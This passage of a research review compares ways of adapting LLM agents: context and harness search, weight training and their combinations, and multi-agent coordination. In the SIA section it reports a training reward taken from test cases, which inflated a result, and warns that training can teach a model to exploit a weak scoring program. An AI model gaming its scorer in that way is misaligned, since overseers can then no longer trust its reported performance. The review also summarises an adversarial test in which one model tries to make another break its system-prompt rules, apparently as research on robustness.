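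The first test moved from tool use to financial calculations and then to biology. GEPA's finance accuracy rose by almost 40% during the finance stage, then fell almost to its starting level by the end of the biology stage. ACE's finance accuracy also rose and fell, but by less. SDFT was the only method to finish at or above its starting accuracy in all three subjects. SDPO finished above its starting accuracy in finance and biology, and both self-distillation methods kept tool-use accuracy at around 55–60%.

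Part of GEPA's loss comes from having to use one prompt for every subject. A developer could instead save the finance prompt and reload it for finance questions. The scoring also gave zero to any answer in the wrong format, and each subject required a different format, so some of the apparent loss may come from formatting errors rather than lost skill.

The second test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, together with 50 facts that stayed the same. The score was the share of answers whose words overlapped enough with the correct answer. GEPA scored highest on changed facts, with 0.18 at the first stage and 0.24 at the last, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's stable-fact score fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the original model, with a maximum gain of 6.2 points, and did not gain on changed facts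 at the expense of stable ones.

These differences are not robust. The test had only 50 stable facts, so GEPA's drop on them amounts to three facts. GEPA's search was also rewarded on a validation set that included changed facts, which may have inflated its scores on them. And many of the changes were only formatting edits. When Harrington and colleagues removed those and gave partial credit, SDFT no longer damaged the stable facts, but it did not learn the changed ones either. GRPO and SDPO both ended at about 0.22 on changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the original model. The cleaned test supports a small advantage for GRPO and SDPO over supervised fine-tuning and SDFT, but gives little evidence of the original trade-off.

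In the third test, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. These price movements are mostly noise. GRPO got worse on both past and future years, probably because a poor judgment that turns out right by luck earns the same reward as a sound one. GEPA also got worse on future years, and ACE fitted past years but did not predict later ones. SDFT stayed near 50% on past years and reached about 62% on future ones. By then only one future year remained, with 50 test reports, so 62% means 31 correct predictions. Guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

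A final test used chains of actions in a simulated Gmail, where each step depends on the one before. On three-step chains, ACE raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 32.4% to 46.5%, and supervised fine-tuning raised that of an 8-billion-parameter model from zero to 40.0%. ACE learned from its own attempts at 25–30 chains, while the smaller model imitated 1,224 successful attempts by a 32-billion-parameter teacher. Both methods can help with this kind of work, but the test doesn't show which makes better use of the same experience, because both the model sizes and the experience differed.

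In the self-distillation results, the name SDPO probably refers to two different methods. Harrington and colleagues describe it as "sequential DPO" and trained on pairs of high- and low-scoring attempts. The SDPO of Hübotter and colleagues uses no such pairs and learns from the model's own predictions with feedback in its context. The SDPO results from Harrington and colleagues should therefore not count for or against those in the other two papers. Harrington and colleagues also adapted SDFT to use the previous stage's model as the teacher, which pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour. That would help it retain old skills but make it slow to learn new facts.

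### An adversary that adapts

Fallah and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B in 100 scenarios, each of which required it to follow several rules in its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. Another model tried to make it break the rules and adjusted its approach in response to feedback. Without adaptation, Qwen3-8B followed its rules 27.2% of the time.

The agent attempted each scenario only once, in five blocks of 20. GRPO needs several attempts at the same scenario to compare, so the team used PPO, REINFORCE++ and SDPO with a replay buffer. The in-context agent kept a record of earlier exchanges, with the verdict and written feedback on each.

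| Method | Scenarios not yet seen | All scenarios, at the end | Loss on earlier scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 27.2% | – |
| In context | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 points |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 43.9% | 8.3 points |
| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% | 5.4 points |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 points |

The final scores, which are usually quoted, include scenarios that the agent had already trained on. The first column covers only scenarios the agent had not yet reached, so it is closer to the score that Mirtaheri and colleagues used. SDPO's lead over in-context learning is 51 points in the final scores and 33 in the first column, which is still very large.

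Much of SDPO's success depended on reusing old attempts. The team varied the replay age, the maximum number of updates for which an attempt stays in the buffer:

| Maximum replay age | 1 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++, final success | 31.2% | 35.8% | 43.9% | Collapsed |
| SDPO, final success | 45.3% | 52.1% | 68.4% | 75.2% |

Each update drew 32 examples from a buffer that could hold 512. Over 50 updates, the system would draw a given example about three times from a full buffer, or 25 times from a buffer of 64. With almost no reuse, REINFORCE++ was only 4 points better than no adaptation. Raising the limit on replay age helped until the stored attempts differed too much from the current policy, and SDPO tolerated older attempts than REINFORCE++ did. Replay age and learning rate were the most important settings, and the team chose both through trial runs on this task.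 Its published search ranges include no settings for the in-context agent, so the team probably tuned the weight updates more.

### Where the results actually differ

Mirtaheri and colleagues and Fallah and colleagues started with unadapted agents that scored almost the same, 28.8% and 27.2%. Ordinary reinforcement learning then improved results on new tasks by similar amounts, about 8 points with GRPO and 10 with PPO. The papers disagree about the other two methods, context and SDPO. In one paper, context added 21 points and SDPO lost 2, while in the other, context added about one point and SDPO gained 34.

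| | Mirtaheri and colleagues | Harrington and colleagues | Fallah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B, plus a 32B model for ACE's web test | Qwen3-8B |
| Experience | 21–44 tasks per environment | About 500 examples per stage | 100 scenarios |
| Attempts per task | 32, or 48 for SDPO | 8 for GRPO | 1 |
| What the context carries | Whole attempts, up to 75,776 tokens | A prompt or playbook | Exchanges with verdicts and feedback, up to 20,000 tokens |
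| Route with the larger gain | Context | Depends on the change | Weights |

Model size explains little, because the main models have 8 or 9 billion parameters. Qwen3.5 is a newer generation and may use its context better, but that alone would not make SDPO worse. It is also unclear whether a larger model would gain more from context or from weight updates. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) found less capable models harder to improve through harness changes, which suggests that learning through text will work better as models improve. Self-distillation also works better with larger models. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), SDFT did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by four points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion. Hübotter and colleagues likewise found that SDPO did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter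 model.

Sequence length is a better candidate, but it cannot explain why context helped so much in one test and so little in the other from the start. It may decide which approach eventually wins, since weights can still be updated with new experience after the context is full. The database result fits this, because GRPO caught up with context in the longest of the four main sequences. But in the test by Fallah and colleagues, SDPO was already doing very well on unseen scenarios after the first block of 20, which is about as many tasks as the xarray sequence contained.

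More attempts per task should help reinforcement learning, yet weight updates did worse in the paper that allowed 32 attempts than in the one that allowed one. But extra attempts also helped learning in context. With 16 attempts per round, the harness could often find a success worth keeping, while an agent with one attempt had to keep it whether or not it succeeded.

### Feedback and the contents of the context

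SDPO's reversal is partly due to the feedback shown to the teacher. On programming problems, Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO reached 39.9% when the teacher saw only the failed program's output, 42.6% when it saw only a successful solution from another of the model's attempts, and 48.3% when it saw both. Adding the failed attempt lowered the result to 44.5%, because the teacher then tended to repeat it.

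In the test by Fallah and colleagues, the feedback taught much the same lesson every time, to put the system prompt's rules ahead of the user's requests. An update that strengthens this habit in one scenario should help in the next. In the test by Mirtaheri and colleagues, the teacher usually saw either a solution from another attempt at the same task or the number of tests passed. The details of a correct patch for one xarray bug help little with the next one, and a teacher that has seen the patch does not need to investigate.

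*Rebellious Student* (2026) reports a related failure on mathematics, where SDPO strongly suppressed words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often come just before a model rechecks its work. The score of the base version of Qwen3-8B, which has not been trained as an assistant, fell to zero within 20 steps. So self-distillation seems riskier on tasks where the model has to explore or recheck its work than on following rules already in the prompt, which requires less of either.

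Replay accounts for another part of the difference. Mirtaheri and colleagues used each round of attempts for one SDPO update and then discarded it. Reusing the attempts more might have improved SDPO's results on the other four environments. But SDPO still gained 18 points in the adversarial test at a replay age of one, which is close to their setup, so the lack of reuse is unlikely to be the main reason that SDPO lowered success on AppWorld by 13 points.

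The adversary experiment was also a weaker test of context. The in-context agent had about a quarter as much space, and its records left out its own earlier responses. Since it failed most scenarios, most of its records described failures. Which past attempts the agent kept made a large difference on AppWorld, where policies that kept only successes scored 78% and those that also kept failures scored 63–67%. On xarray, though, the best policy kept failures.

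A better record would probably have helped the in-context agent, but the agent would have needed another 33 points to match SDPO on unseen scenarios. Hübotter and colleagues compared context with weight updates on nine very hard programming problems, using Qwen3-8B and up to 2,750 attempts at each problem. SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for retrying with no memory and 35.6% for an agent that kept earlier feedback in context. Keeping past attempts as well as feedback made the in-context agent worse, which gives reason to doubt that recording whole attempts is always better.

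That agent had no success to imitate until it had solved the problem. Its context also filled up after about 1,000 attempts, and the harness then discarded the oldest feedback. SDPO had neither limitation. But the same problem came up thousands of times, so an update did not have to help with any other task.

### Facts the agent lacks and habits it has to change

The explanation that covers the most results is that past attempts in context, like written lessons, help most when they supply information the agent lacks, and less when the agent already has the information but does not act on it. In the adversarial test, the system prompt contained every rule, and the in-context agent, which also had feedback on its earlier mistakes, did no better than an agent without that feedback.

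Kim and colleagues tested this idea more cleanly by applying harness search and weight training separately to the same 2-billion-parameter model on two kinds of task. On questions that required a document search, the agent needed better access to information, which code could supply. Harness search matched the best accuracy from training with 5.79% as many rollouts. It raised the share of attempts that retrieved a document containing the answer from 26.9% to 60.6%, while training improved retrieval only modestly.

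On mathematics, the model hit the token limit in 95.8% of its responses, often before giving an answer. Harness search tested limits on response length, limits on the number of turns and a final prompt for the answer, but accuracy reached only 0.42%, so instructions to be brief were evidently not enough to change how this model worked through a problem. Training on the model's own correct solutions cut the share of responses that hit the limit to 30.8% and raised accuracy to 15.42%.

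The division between facts and habits is not absolute. In the search task, once the agent had found the document containing the answer, it answered correctly 79.9% of the time after training and 57.3% after harness search. Context can also change habits. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that transferring retained attempts from any of the other three environments raised success on xarray, although those attempts contained no information about its code. They must have conveyed something more general, perhaps how to work through a task and submit an answer in time. The same kind of transfer lowered success on AppWorld, where the borrowed habits seem to have interfered.

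The changed-facts test fits this pattern less well. Models trained with GRPO and SDPO learned a few new facts through weight updates, and experiments by O'Neill and colleagues show that weights can hold facts if the training examples are varied enough. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that, with a few dozen tasks to learn from, text conveys usable information more efficiently than training does, while training more reliably changes how a model uses information it already has.

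None of the three teams ran the most direct test of this, which would have two parts. The first would put whole successful attempts in the context of the agent facing the adversary. If context then caught up with SDPO, the weak in-context baseline would better explain the gap. The second would give SDPO a replay buffer on the xarray and AppWorld tasks. If SDPO then caught up with context, the important difference would be how often the system reused its data.

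A developer can find out with fairly little effort which kind of problem an agent has. Kim and colleagues suggest a short harness search before any extensive training. For the database agent, that might mean adding a description of the columns and a few successful queries to the context, then testing the agent on new questions. If it still submits unchecked answers after being clearly told to check them, it probably needs training or a harness that enforces the check.

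## Does updating both text and weights work better than either alone?

Updating both usually works better than updating either alone, as long as the text and the weights keep adapting to each other. The gain is often only a few percentage points, as when Mirtaheri and colleagues added GRPO to an agent's retained attempts. The gain can disappear if a developer finishes one kind of update before starting the other.

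Researchers combine text and weight updates in three ways. Some alternate between updating the text and updating the weights on the same tasks. Others train a model to write better notes or use them better. A third group trains the text's effect into the weights so that the agent no longer needs the text.

### The Fast-Slow Training loop

Fast-Slow Training (FST), which Tiwari and colleagues introduced in May 2026, alternates GEPA's prompt search with reinforcement learning. Each cycle has four steps:

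1. The program sets aside the questions for the next six weight updates.
2. GEPA looks for better prompts on those questions, starting from the previous cycle's prompts. The current model makes the attempts, and GPT-5.2 reads them and proposes edits. The search returns four or eight prompts with different strengths.
3. The model attempts each question eight times, with the attempts divided equally among the prompts.
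4. Reinforcement learning compares all eight attempts and updates the weights, much as GRPO does. After six updates, a new cycle begins.

The prompt search can produce the first successes that reinforcement learning needs. In one test, the model had to find a path through a network in which only one of 25 branches led to the goal. Before training, it found no correct path in 16 attempts at each of 50 problems. With reinforcement learning alone, the reward stayed near zero for about 250 steps. With FST, it began to rise around step 50, because GEPA could use written feedback on where each path went wrong, while reinforcement learning had only rewards of zero to learn from.

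### Fitted ceilings and measured scores

In the main experiments, mostly with Qwen3-8B, FST matched the best score of reinforcement learning alone in a third as many training steps on code prediction (working out what a Python function returns) and fact verification. On mathematics it needed 1.4 times fewer steps. To estimate where each method would level off, Tiwari and colleagues fitted a curve to its accuracy during training:

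R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

Here C is the amount of training, R₀ is the starting accuracy, and A is the accuracy that the curve approaches. C_mid is the amount of training at which accuracy has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply accuracy rises.

| Task | Ceiling, reinforcement learning alone | Ceiling, FST |
|---|---|---|
| Code prediction | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Mathematics | 46.4% | 49.2% |
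| Fact verification | 17.3% | 25.0% |

These ceilings are extrapolations, and the measured leads were smaller. After 1,100 steps of code prediction, FST scored 43.7% and reinforcement learning alone scored 41.4%. On fact verification, FST's best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) scored 22.9%, and reinforcement learning's scored 19.7%. The reinforcement learning score is above its fitted ceiling, partly because choosing the best checkpoint favours lucky scores. With the larger Qwen3-32B, the best checkpoints were only 1.3 points apart, at 22.3% and 21.0%. The results are good evidence that FST does better, but the fitted curves probably exaggerate its lead.

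Prompt search adds 18–48% to the number of attempts per training step. FST still matched reinforcement learning with about half as many total attempts on code prediction and fact verification, and 16% fewer on mathematics. The time saving is less certain. On code prediction, each step took 329 seconds instead of 163, so a threefold reduction in steps cuts total time by about a third. If steps also took twice as long on mathematics, FST would be slower overall. On fact verification, reusing attempts from the prompt search cut the time per step by 29%. Calls to GPT-5.2 cost less than $10 per run.

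### Smaller weight changes and later tasks

At the same accuracy, FST had changed the model's weights less than reinforcement learning alone had, with a KL divergence from the original model up to 70% lower. On mathematics, however, the two methods were about equal. Tiwari and colleagues think this is because their mathematics runs started from a different model, which followed instructions less well and so gained less from prompts.

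A lower divergence partly means that the weights have learned less of the task. On code prediction, much of the ability gained through FST depended on the evolved prompt. The FST-trained model scored 43.1% with that prompt but only 25.1% without it, while a model trained with reinforcement learning scored 38.1% without any evolved prompt.

FST left the model better able to learn a new task than ordinary reinforcement learning did. After training on mathematics with FST, the model learned fact verification about as well as the original model did, without the collapse that followed ordinary reinforcement learning. When the first task was physics, the FST-trained model reached 24.2% on fact verification after 400 steps, compared with 19.9% for the model trained with reinforcement learning alone.

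A longer test moved through fact verification, code prediction and physics, with 200 steps on each. The methods differed most on code prediction:

| Method | Code prediction at the end of all three tasks |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| With replay of earlier tasks | 19.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 20.2% |
| With one prompt search at the start of each task | 34.2% |
| FST | 40.6% |

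Accuracy on fact verification stayed at 44–46% with every method, so FST's advantage came from learning the new task better, not from forgetting less. A KL penalty didn't help, at least at the one strength tested, which suggests that staying close to the original model isn't enough to preserve plasticity. The evolving prompt seems to account for most of FST's advantage. With the tasks in another order, FST again led on code prediction, by 37.1% to 23.8%, but reinforcement learning led by 49.0% to 45.6% on fact verification, which was now the last task.

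### Why a prompt goes stale

GEPA writes prompts to correct the current model's mistakes. For example, FST's evolved prompt for code prediction repeatedly warned against inventing placeholder numbers. Further training can make such a warning unnecessary or create new mistakes that the prompt doesn't cover. Suppose an early prompt tells the database agent to list every table before answering. Once training has taught the model which tables exist, that instruction wastes a query on every question and lowers the reward by 1/15 of the maximum.

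The weights also become dependent on the prompts used in training. On fact verification, the model trained with FST scored 21.2% with its own prompt and 17.9% with a prompt that GEPA had written for the original model.

This mismatch helps explain why optimising the prompt once, before training, added nothing to reinforcement learning. GEPA raised the original model's accuracy from 22.8% to 30.2% on code prediction and from 2.6% to 10.1% on fact verification. When Tiwari and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning with that prompt fixed, accuracy reached 41.5% and 19.3%, compared with 41.4% and 19.7% for reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning had apparently taught the model whatever the prompt contained. A larger budget for the initial prompt search made no difference. These runs are also evidence against the idea that FST does better only because GPT-5.2 passes on knowledge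 through the prompts, since the fixed prompt could have done that too.

Searching for a prompt after training worked better, raising accuracy on fact verification from 16.4% to 19.3%, but this was still below FST's 21.2%. Searching less often during training also lowered accuracy. On code prediction, accuracy fell from 42.8% to 39.9% when GEPA ran every 48 updates instead of every six, though the search's share of all attempts also fell, from 42% to 6%.

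Even frequent prompt searches can add almost nothing to reinforcement learning. When GEPA kept a single prompt and could rewrite it completely in each cycle, FST scored 39.9% on code prediction at step 500, compared with 39.7% for reinforcement learning alone. Limiting GEPA to small edits raised FST's score to 41.1%, and keeping eight prompts raised it to 42.8%.

### Changing the harness as well

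Kim and colleagues' system, WHALE, can change the rest of the harness as well as the prompt, so it can address problems that a prompt can't fix, such as a search tool that returns too little text. It first goes through 60% of the training questions and trains the model on its own successful attempts. It then runs six rounds of harness search, in which Claude Opus 4.7 proposes changes to the code, before repeating both steps.

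Kim and colleagues compared WHALE with each kind of update alone and with a version of the loop that could change only prompts and weights. They call this version FST, but it uses WHALE's update methods instead of GEPA and reinforcement learning.

| Method | Document search | Mathematics | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness only | 38.3% | 0.4% | 19.8% |
| Weights only | 38.3% | 15.4% | 22.2% |
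| Prompts and weights | 35.3% | 17.9% | 25.7% |
| WHALE | 48.3% | 24.8% | 29.8% |

Whether an update helped depended on what limited the agent. In document search, the starting harness returned one passage, cut to 200 tokens, and allowed only two turns. Neither training nor a new prompt could make the harness return more. Updating both prompts and weights did worse than updating either alone, perhaps because the model kept adapting to prompts that the next round of prompt search replaced.

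In mathematics, the model's responses had to become shorter before changes to the harness could help much. After WHALE's first round of training, a harness search using 4,608 attempts raised the share of responses with a readable final answer from 0.8% to 4.4%. With the original weights, a search using ten times as many attempts raised that share only from 0% to 0.6%.

The order and length of the updates also mattered. Completing all the training before starting the harness search gave 43.0% on document search, well below WHALE, and 15.6% on mathematics, only 0.2 points more than training alone. The harness kept improving on the 256 mathematics problems used for the search, but those improvements barely carried over to the test problems. With only two rounds of search per cycle and very little training between them, the mathematics run became unstable, which Kim and colleagues attribute to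 accepting a harness that had scored well by luck. On both tasks, the best fixed schedule paired short training phases with six rounds of search.

Each of these scores is the highest that a method reached on the test questions at any point, which inflates them, and the mathematics test has only 60 problems. WHALE's lead on all three tasks is still fairly convincing, because it also came first on all ten datasets that make up the tests.

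In *SIA*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chooses whether to update the harness or the weights of the task model, gpt-oss-120b, and can also choose the training algorithm. In all three published tasks, it updated the harness first and switched to the weights when progress stalled.

| Task | Starting harness | Best with harness updates | Best after adding weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying criminal charges in Chinese cases (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
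| Writing fast code for a graphics chip (score, higher is faster) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Cleaning up gene-activity data (score out of 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

These results show that weight updates can help after a harness search has stalled, but not that the combination was necessary, because the experiment never tested weight updates alone. The legal result is also inflated, because the model wrote programs to classify the cases and its training reward came from running those programs on the test cases.

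The biology result is an odd example of something that only weights can learn. The first trained version of the model added two lines of code that rounded the estimated gene counts to whole numbers and removed negative values. The harness search never proposed these lines, but a developer could have added them to the harness. A search may therefore stall even when the harness could still be improved.

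The SIA team also warns that both kinds of update optimize the same score. A harness can expose a weakness in the scoring program, and training can then teach the model to exploit it. The harness and model may score very well together but fail when either one changes.

### Learning rules and training a note-writer

The same attempts can be used both to write rules and to update weights. In *Joint Learning of Experiential Rules and Policies for Large Language Model Agents*, Ye and Yu (2026) keep a list of rules for each task and put the highest-rated ones in the agent's context. After eight attempts, GRPO updates a LoRA adapter. A frozen language model then compares the attempts with earlier successes and decides whether to add, edit, merge or re-rate rules.

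On AlfWorld's simulated household tasks, this combination succeeded 61.5% of the time, compared with 57.8% for GRPO alone. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it succeeded 64.1% of the time, compared with 56.2%. The rules helped most on longer tasks, such as finding and placing two objects, where success rose from 33.9% to 42.5%. But GRPO alone did better on two simpler kinds of task, including picking up and placing a single object (78.5% compared with 72.2%). Extra rules may hinder the agent when the task is short. Progress also slowed when Ye and Yu stopped updating the rules early in training, much as FST lost accuracy when its prompts changed less often.

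Another option is to train only the model that writes the notes. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Player to Master*, pair a trainable note-writer with a frozen model that plays rock-paper-scissors or poker. After each game, the writer reads the record and its previous note, then writes a new note of up to 512 tokens about the opponent's habits and how to exploit them. The player sees this note in the next game. The note's advantage is the result of that game minus the average result in parallel attempts:

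Âᵢₜ = rᵢ,ₜ₊₁ − mean(r₁,ₜ₊₁, …, r_G,ₜ₊₁)

Suppose four versions of the first note lead to scores of 4, 2, 0 and −2 in the second game. The average is 1, so the notes have advantages of 3, 1, −1 and −3. In poker, all the parallel attempts use the same cards, so a lucky deal does not make a note look useful. Judging each note by only the next game gives a less noisy signal than adding up the scores from all later games, but it gives no credit for information that becomes useful only after that game.

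The table shows average results over five games against the same opponent, with Qwen2.5-14B as the player. The rock-paper-scissors score is rounds won minus rounds lost in a six-round game, and the poker score is chips won or lost.

| What the player reads | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier games | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| Full history | 0.02 | −1.22 |
| Notes from an untrained writer | 0.21 | −0.23 |
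| Advice written by experienced players | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Notes from the trained writer | 3.28 | 2.03 |

The trained writer's notes also helped Qwen3-235B, a much larger player that the writer had never trained with. With the notes, Qwen3-235B scored 3.27 at rock-paper-scissors and 1.31 at poker. So notes can improve a model whose weights a developer cannot change. However, the opponents had fixed habits, and each game needed its own writer. Cai and colleagues did not train the player itself, so the results don't show whether the same experience is better used to train the writer or the player.

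### Moving lessons from context into weights

Context distillation can train a model to succeed without a prompt that previously helped it. The model produces an answer with the prompt in its context, and a weight update then makes that answer more likely without the prompt. SDPO uses the same idea, with feedback instead of a prompt.

*P2O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to mathematics problems on which GRPO has few or no successes to learn from. If at most one of six attempts at a problem succeeds, GEPA searches for a prompt that helps the model solve it. The model tries again with that prompt, and GRPO uses the results to update the weights as if the model had been given only the original problem.

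Some tokens in the new answer may make sense only with the prompt. P2O therefore divides each token's probability without the prompt by its probability with the prompt, and leaves the token out of the update if the ratio is below 0.01 or above 10. For example, a token with a probability of 0.5 with the prompt and 0.002 without it has a ratio of 0.004, so P2O ignores it. Without this filter, training went well at first but then collapsed.

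With Qwen3-4B and 5,000 training problems, P2O averaged 63.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 54.9% for GRPO with the same total number of attempts. The gain depended on the quality of the prompts. When Lu and colleagues replaced GEPA with a single round of reflection on each hard problem, the average fell to 50.4%, below GRPO alone. Prompts proposed by the original Qwen model led to better results than those proposed by the stronger Kimi-K2, which gave 58.5%.

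*In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes the help gradually. GRPO training begins with a few worked examples in the context, which show how to call a search engine and use the results. After each period of training, the researchers remove one example, until none remain. Unlike P2O, this method keeps the current examples in the context during each update, so the model never has to do without all of them at once. The examples give the model a reasonable chance of early success without a separate stage of supervised training.

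This method averaged 49.1% on five sets of difficult questions with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, while the best competing method averaged 41.8%. The comparison was between complete training recipes, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from removing the examples gradually.

Distillation doesn't always capture the full benefit of updating both text and weights. Tiwari and colleagues replaced FST's reinforcement learning with distillation from its evolved prompts. The model did better than with a prompt alone but levelled off well below FST. A teacher that differs from the student only in its prompt can pass on what the prompt adds, but reinforcement learning can also produce behaviour that neither of them has yet.

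Moving facts into weights is harder still when they arrive one after another. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) train a 7-billion-parameter model to choose which of its 28 layers to update for each new passage. The training rewards correct answers about that passage and penalises forgetting earlier ones. After each of 100 passages, the model answered 35.4% of the questions about it correctly. By the end, its accuracy on the earlier passages was 20.5%, compared with 1.3% for an existing method called SEAL.

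But the original model answered 28.2% of the questions correctly without being given any of the passages, so the full series of updates made it worse at these questions. Choosing which layers to update added little to retention, since always updating the last ten gave 20.1%.

The method did better when each long document had its own series of updates and the model then answered one question about it. On documents of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, it scored 37.0%, compared with 35.5% for the original model with the whole document in its context. With only 20 documents, that difference is too small to separate the two. Ordinary fine-tuning on one segment after another scored 23.0%, below the 29.5% the original model scored without the document.

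## How much does coordination add when no model is trained?

Without training a model, a developer can change the harness to set how many models work on a task and how they work together. The harness can run several copies of one frozen model, each with its own context, or several different models. Coordination covers dividing the work, assigning roles, passing messages, checking results and combining them into one answer. For the product database, one agent might read the tables and write notes on their columns, a second might write the query, and a third might check whether the prices are in cents.

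Using several agents can help because each starts with a short context that holds only what its part of the task requires. Their mistakes may also differ, so a vote can correct some of them, and an agent that didn't write a query may be more likely to notice an error in it. But every message between agents leaves something out, and if the first agent's notes omit the units, the second agent's answer may be wrong by a factor of 100. Agents can also repeat each other's work, and copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which a vote cannot correct.

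### What to compare a group with

A group of K agents that talks for T rounds calls the model about K × T times. Comparing the group with a single call therefore measures the effect of the extra computation along with that of coordination. The same number of calls could instead be used for self-consistency, in which a model answers the question several times independently and a program picks the most common answer.

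*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a group of agents beat a single pass and the study also reported a baseline with repeated sampling. In 53 of them, the group did not beat that baseline. In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single run averaged 67.0% accuracy across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, and a debate among five agents averaged 71.5%. A vote over the answers those five agents gave before the debate averaged 74.7%, so the discussion itself lowered accuracy. Most of the nine studies set out to challenge claims for multi-agent systems, so 53 out of 123 is not an estimate of how often coordination fails in general.

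Discussion can lower accuracy because agents change each other's answers in both directions. Suppose that in each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents starts out right, one round changes that share by:

(1 − p)·a − p·b

Accuracy falls whenever p is above a/(a + b). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, that threshold is 67%, so a group that starts at 75% accuracy drops to 72.5%. An outside check that rejects wrong changes, such as running the code, reduces b and raises the threshold.

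In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, five copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model debated multiple-choice exam questions and scored 56.7%. A vote over 16 independent answers scored 58.1%, a difference within the margin of error, and used 29% fewer tokens. The debating copies unanimously agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers, so a developer who treats agreement as a sign of confidence would trust the debate too much.

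### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect little from message passing. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M the messages that agents write from it. Then:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

In this inequality, I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Messages written from a context cannot contain more information about the answer than the context does. An ideal reader of the whole context therefore does at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. Real models are not ideal readers, so the inequality does not show which arrangement works better in practice.

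To find out, Tran and Kiela used two sets of questions that require combining several facts, FRAMES and the four-step questions from MuSiQue. The models came from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families. They compared a single agent with five kinds of group:

- a sequential group, where a planner splits the question into steps for successive workers
- parallel workers on separate subtasks
- parallel workers with different roles, including a fact extractor and a sceptic
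- two debaters who answer and then criticise each other
- an ensemble of independent workers, with a judge that picks one answer

Each system had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. With a limit of 1,000, the single agent could use all 1,000, while four workers with different roles had 250 each. The table shows accuracy averaged over the models and question sets.

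| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, none of the systems could reason usefully. At every larger budget, the single agent had the highest average, though by 10,000 tokens three of the groups scored almost as high. Debate scored 3–5 points higher than the standard single agent on MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

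Without a shared limit, a group of five could do five times as much reasoning as a single agent, and nobody could tell whether the extra reasoning or the arrangement had helped. But prompts and final answers did not count towards the limit, so the groups could reread each other's messages without using any of it. Agents could also use less than the limit allowed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000, the sequential group produced about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent. Both differences favour the groups, which makes the single agent's results more impressive. However, the test ignored the time that parallel work can save, and it involved no tools or outside checks.

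Handoffs between agents can lose a correct answer. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, a single agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 124 that the sequential group using the same model missed, and the group solved 72 that the single agent missed. In 23 of the 124, the right answer appeared in the group's reasoning but not in its final answer.

The group did better once the single agent could no longer read its context reliably. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the context's tokens with random ones, the single agent was ahead, but at 70% the sequential group was clearly better. Masking tokens gave a similar crossover, but the single agent was still ahead at the highest levels of deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences.

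### When a fresh context is worth the handoff

Models often make more mistakes as their context grows, even when nothing in it has been corrupted. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) calculate when it is better to hand the work to an agent with a fresh context. They measure the loss at each step as the negative logarithm of the step's chance of success, so that losses can be added along a chain of steps.

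Suppose every token in the context adds λ to the loss and every step adds k tokens. Over L steps, the growing context costs a single agent λk·L(L − 1)/2. If a new agent takes over at each step, there are L − 1 handoffs. Each one costs h for the information it loses and λs for reading a summary of s tokens. The group therefore does better when:

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

With illustrative values of λ = 0.000005, k = 400, s = 300 and h = 0.02, the group wins from 22 steps onwards. If the model performs as well on long contexts as on short ones, λ is zero and the group never wins.

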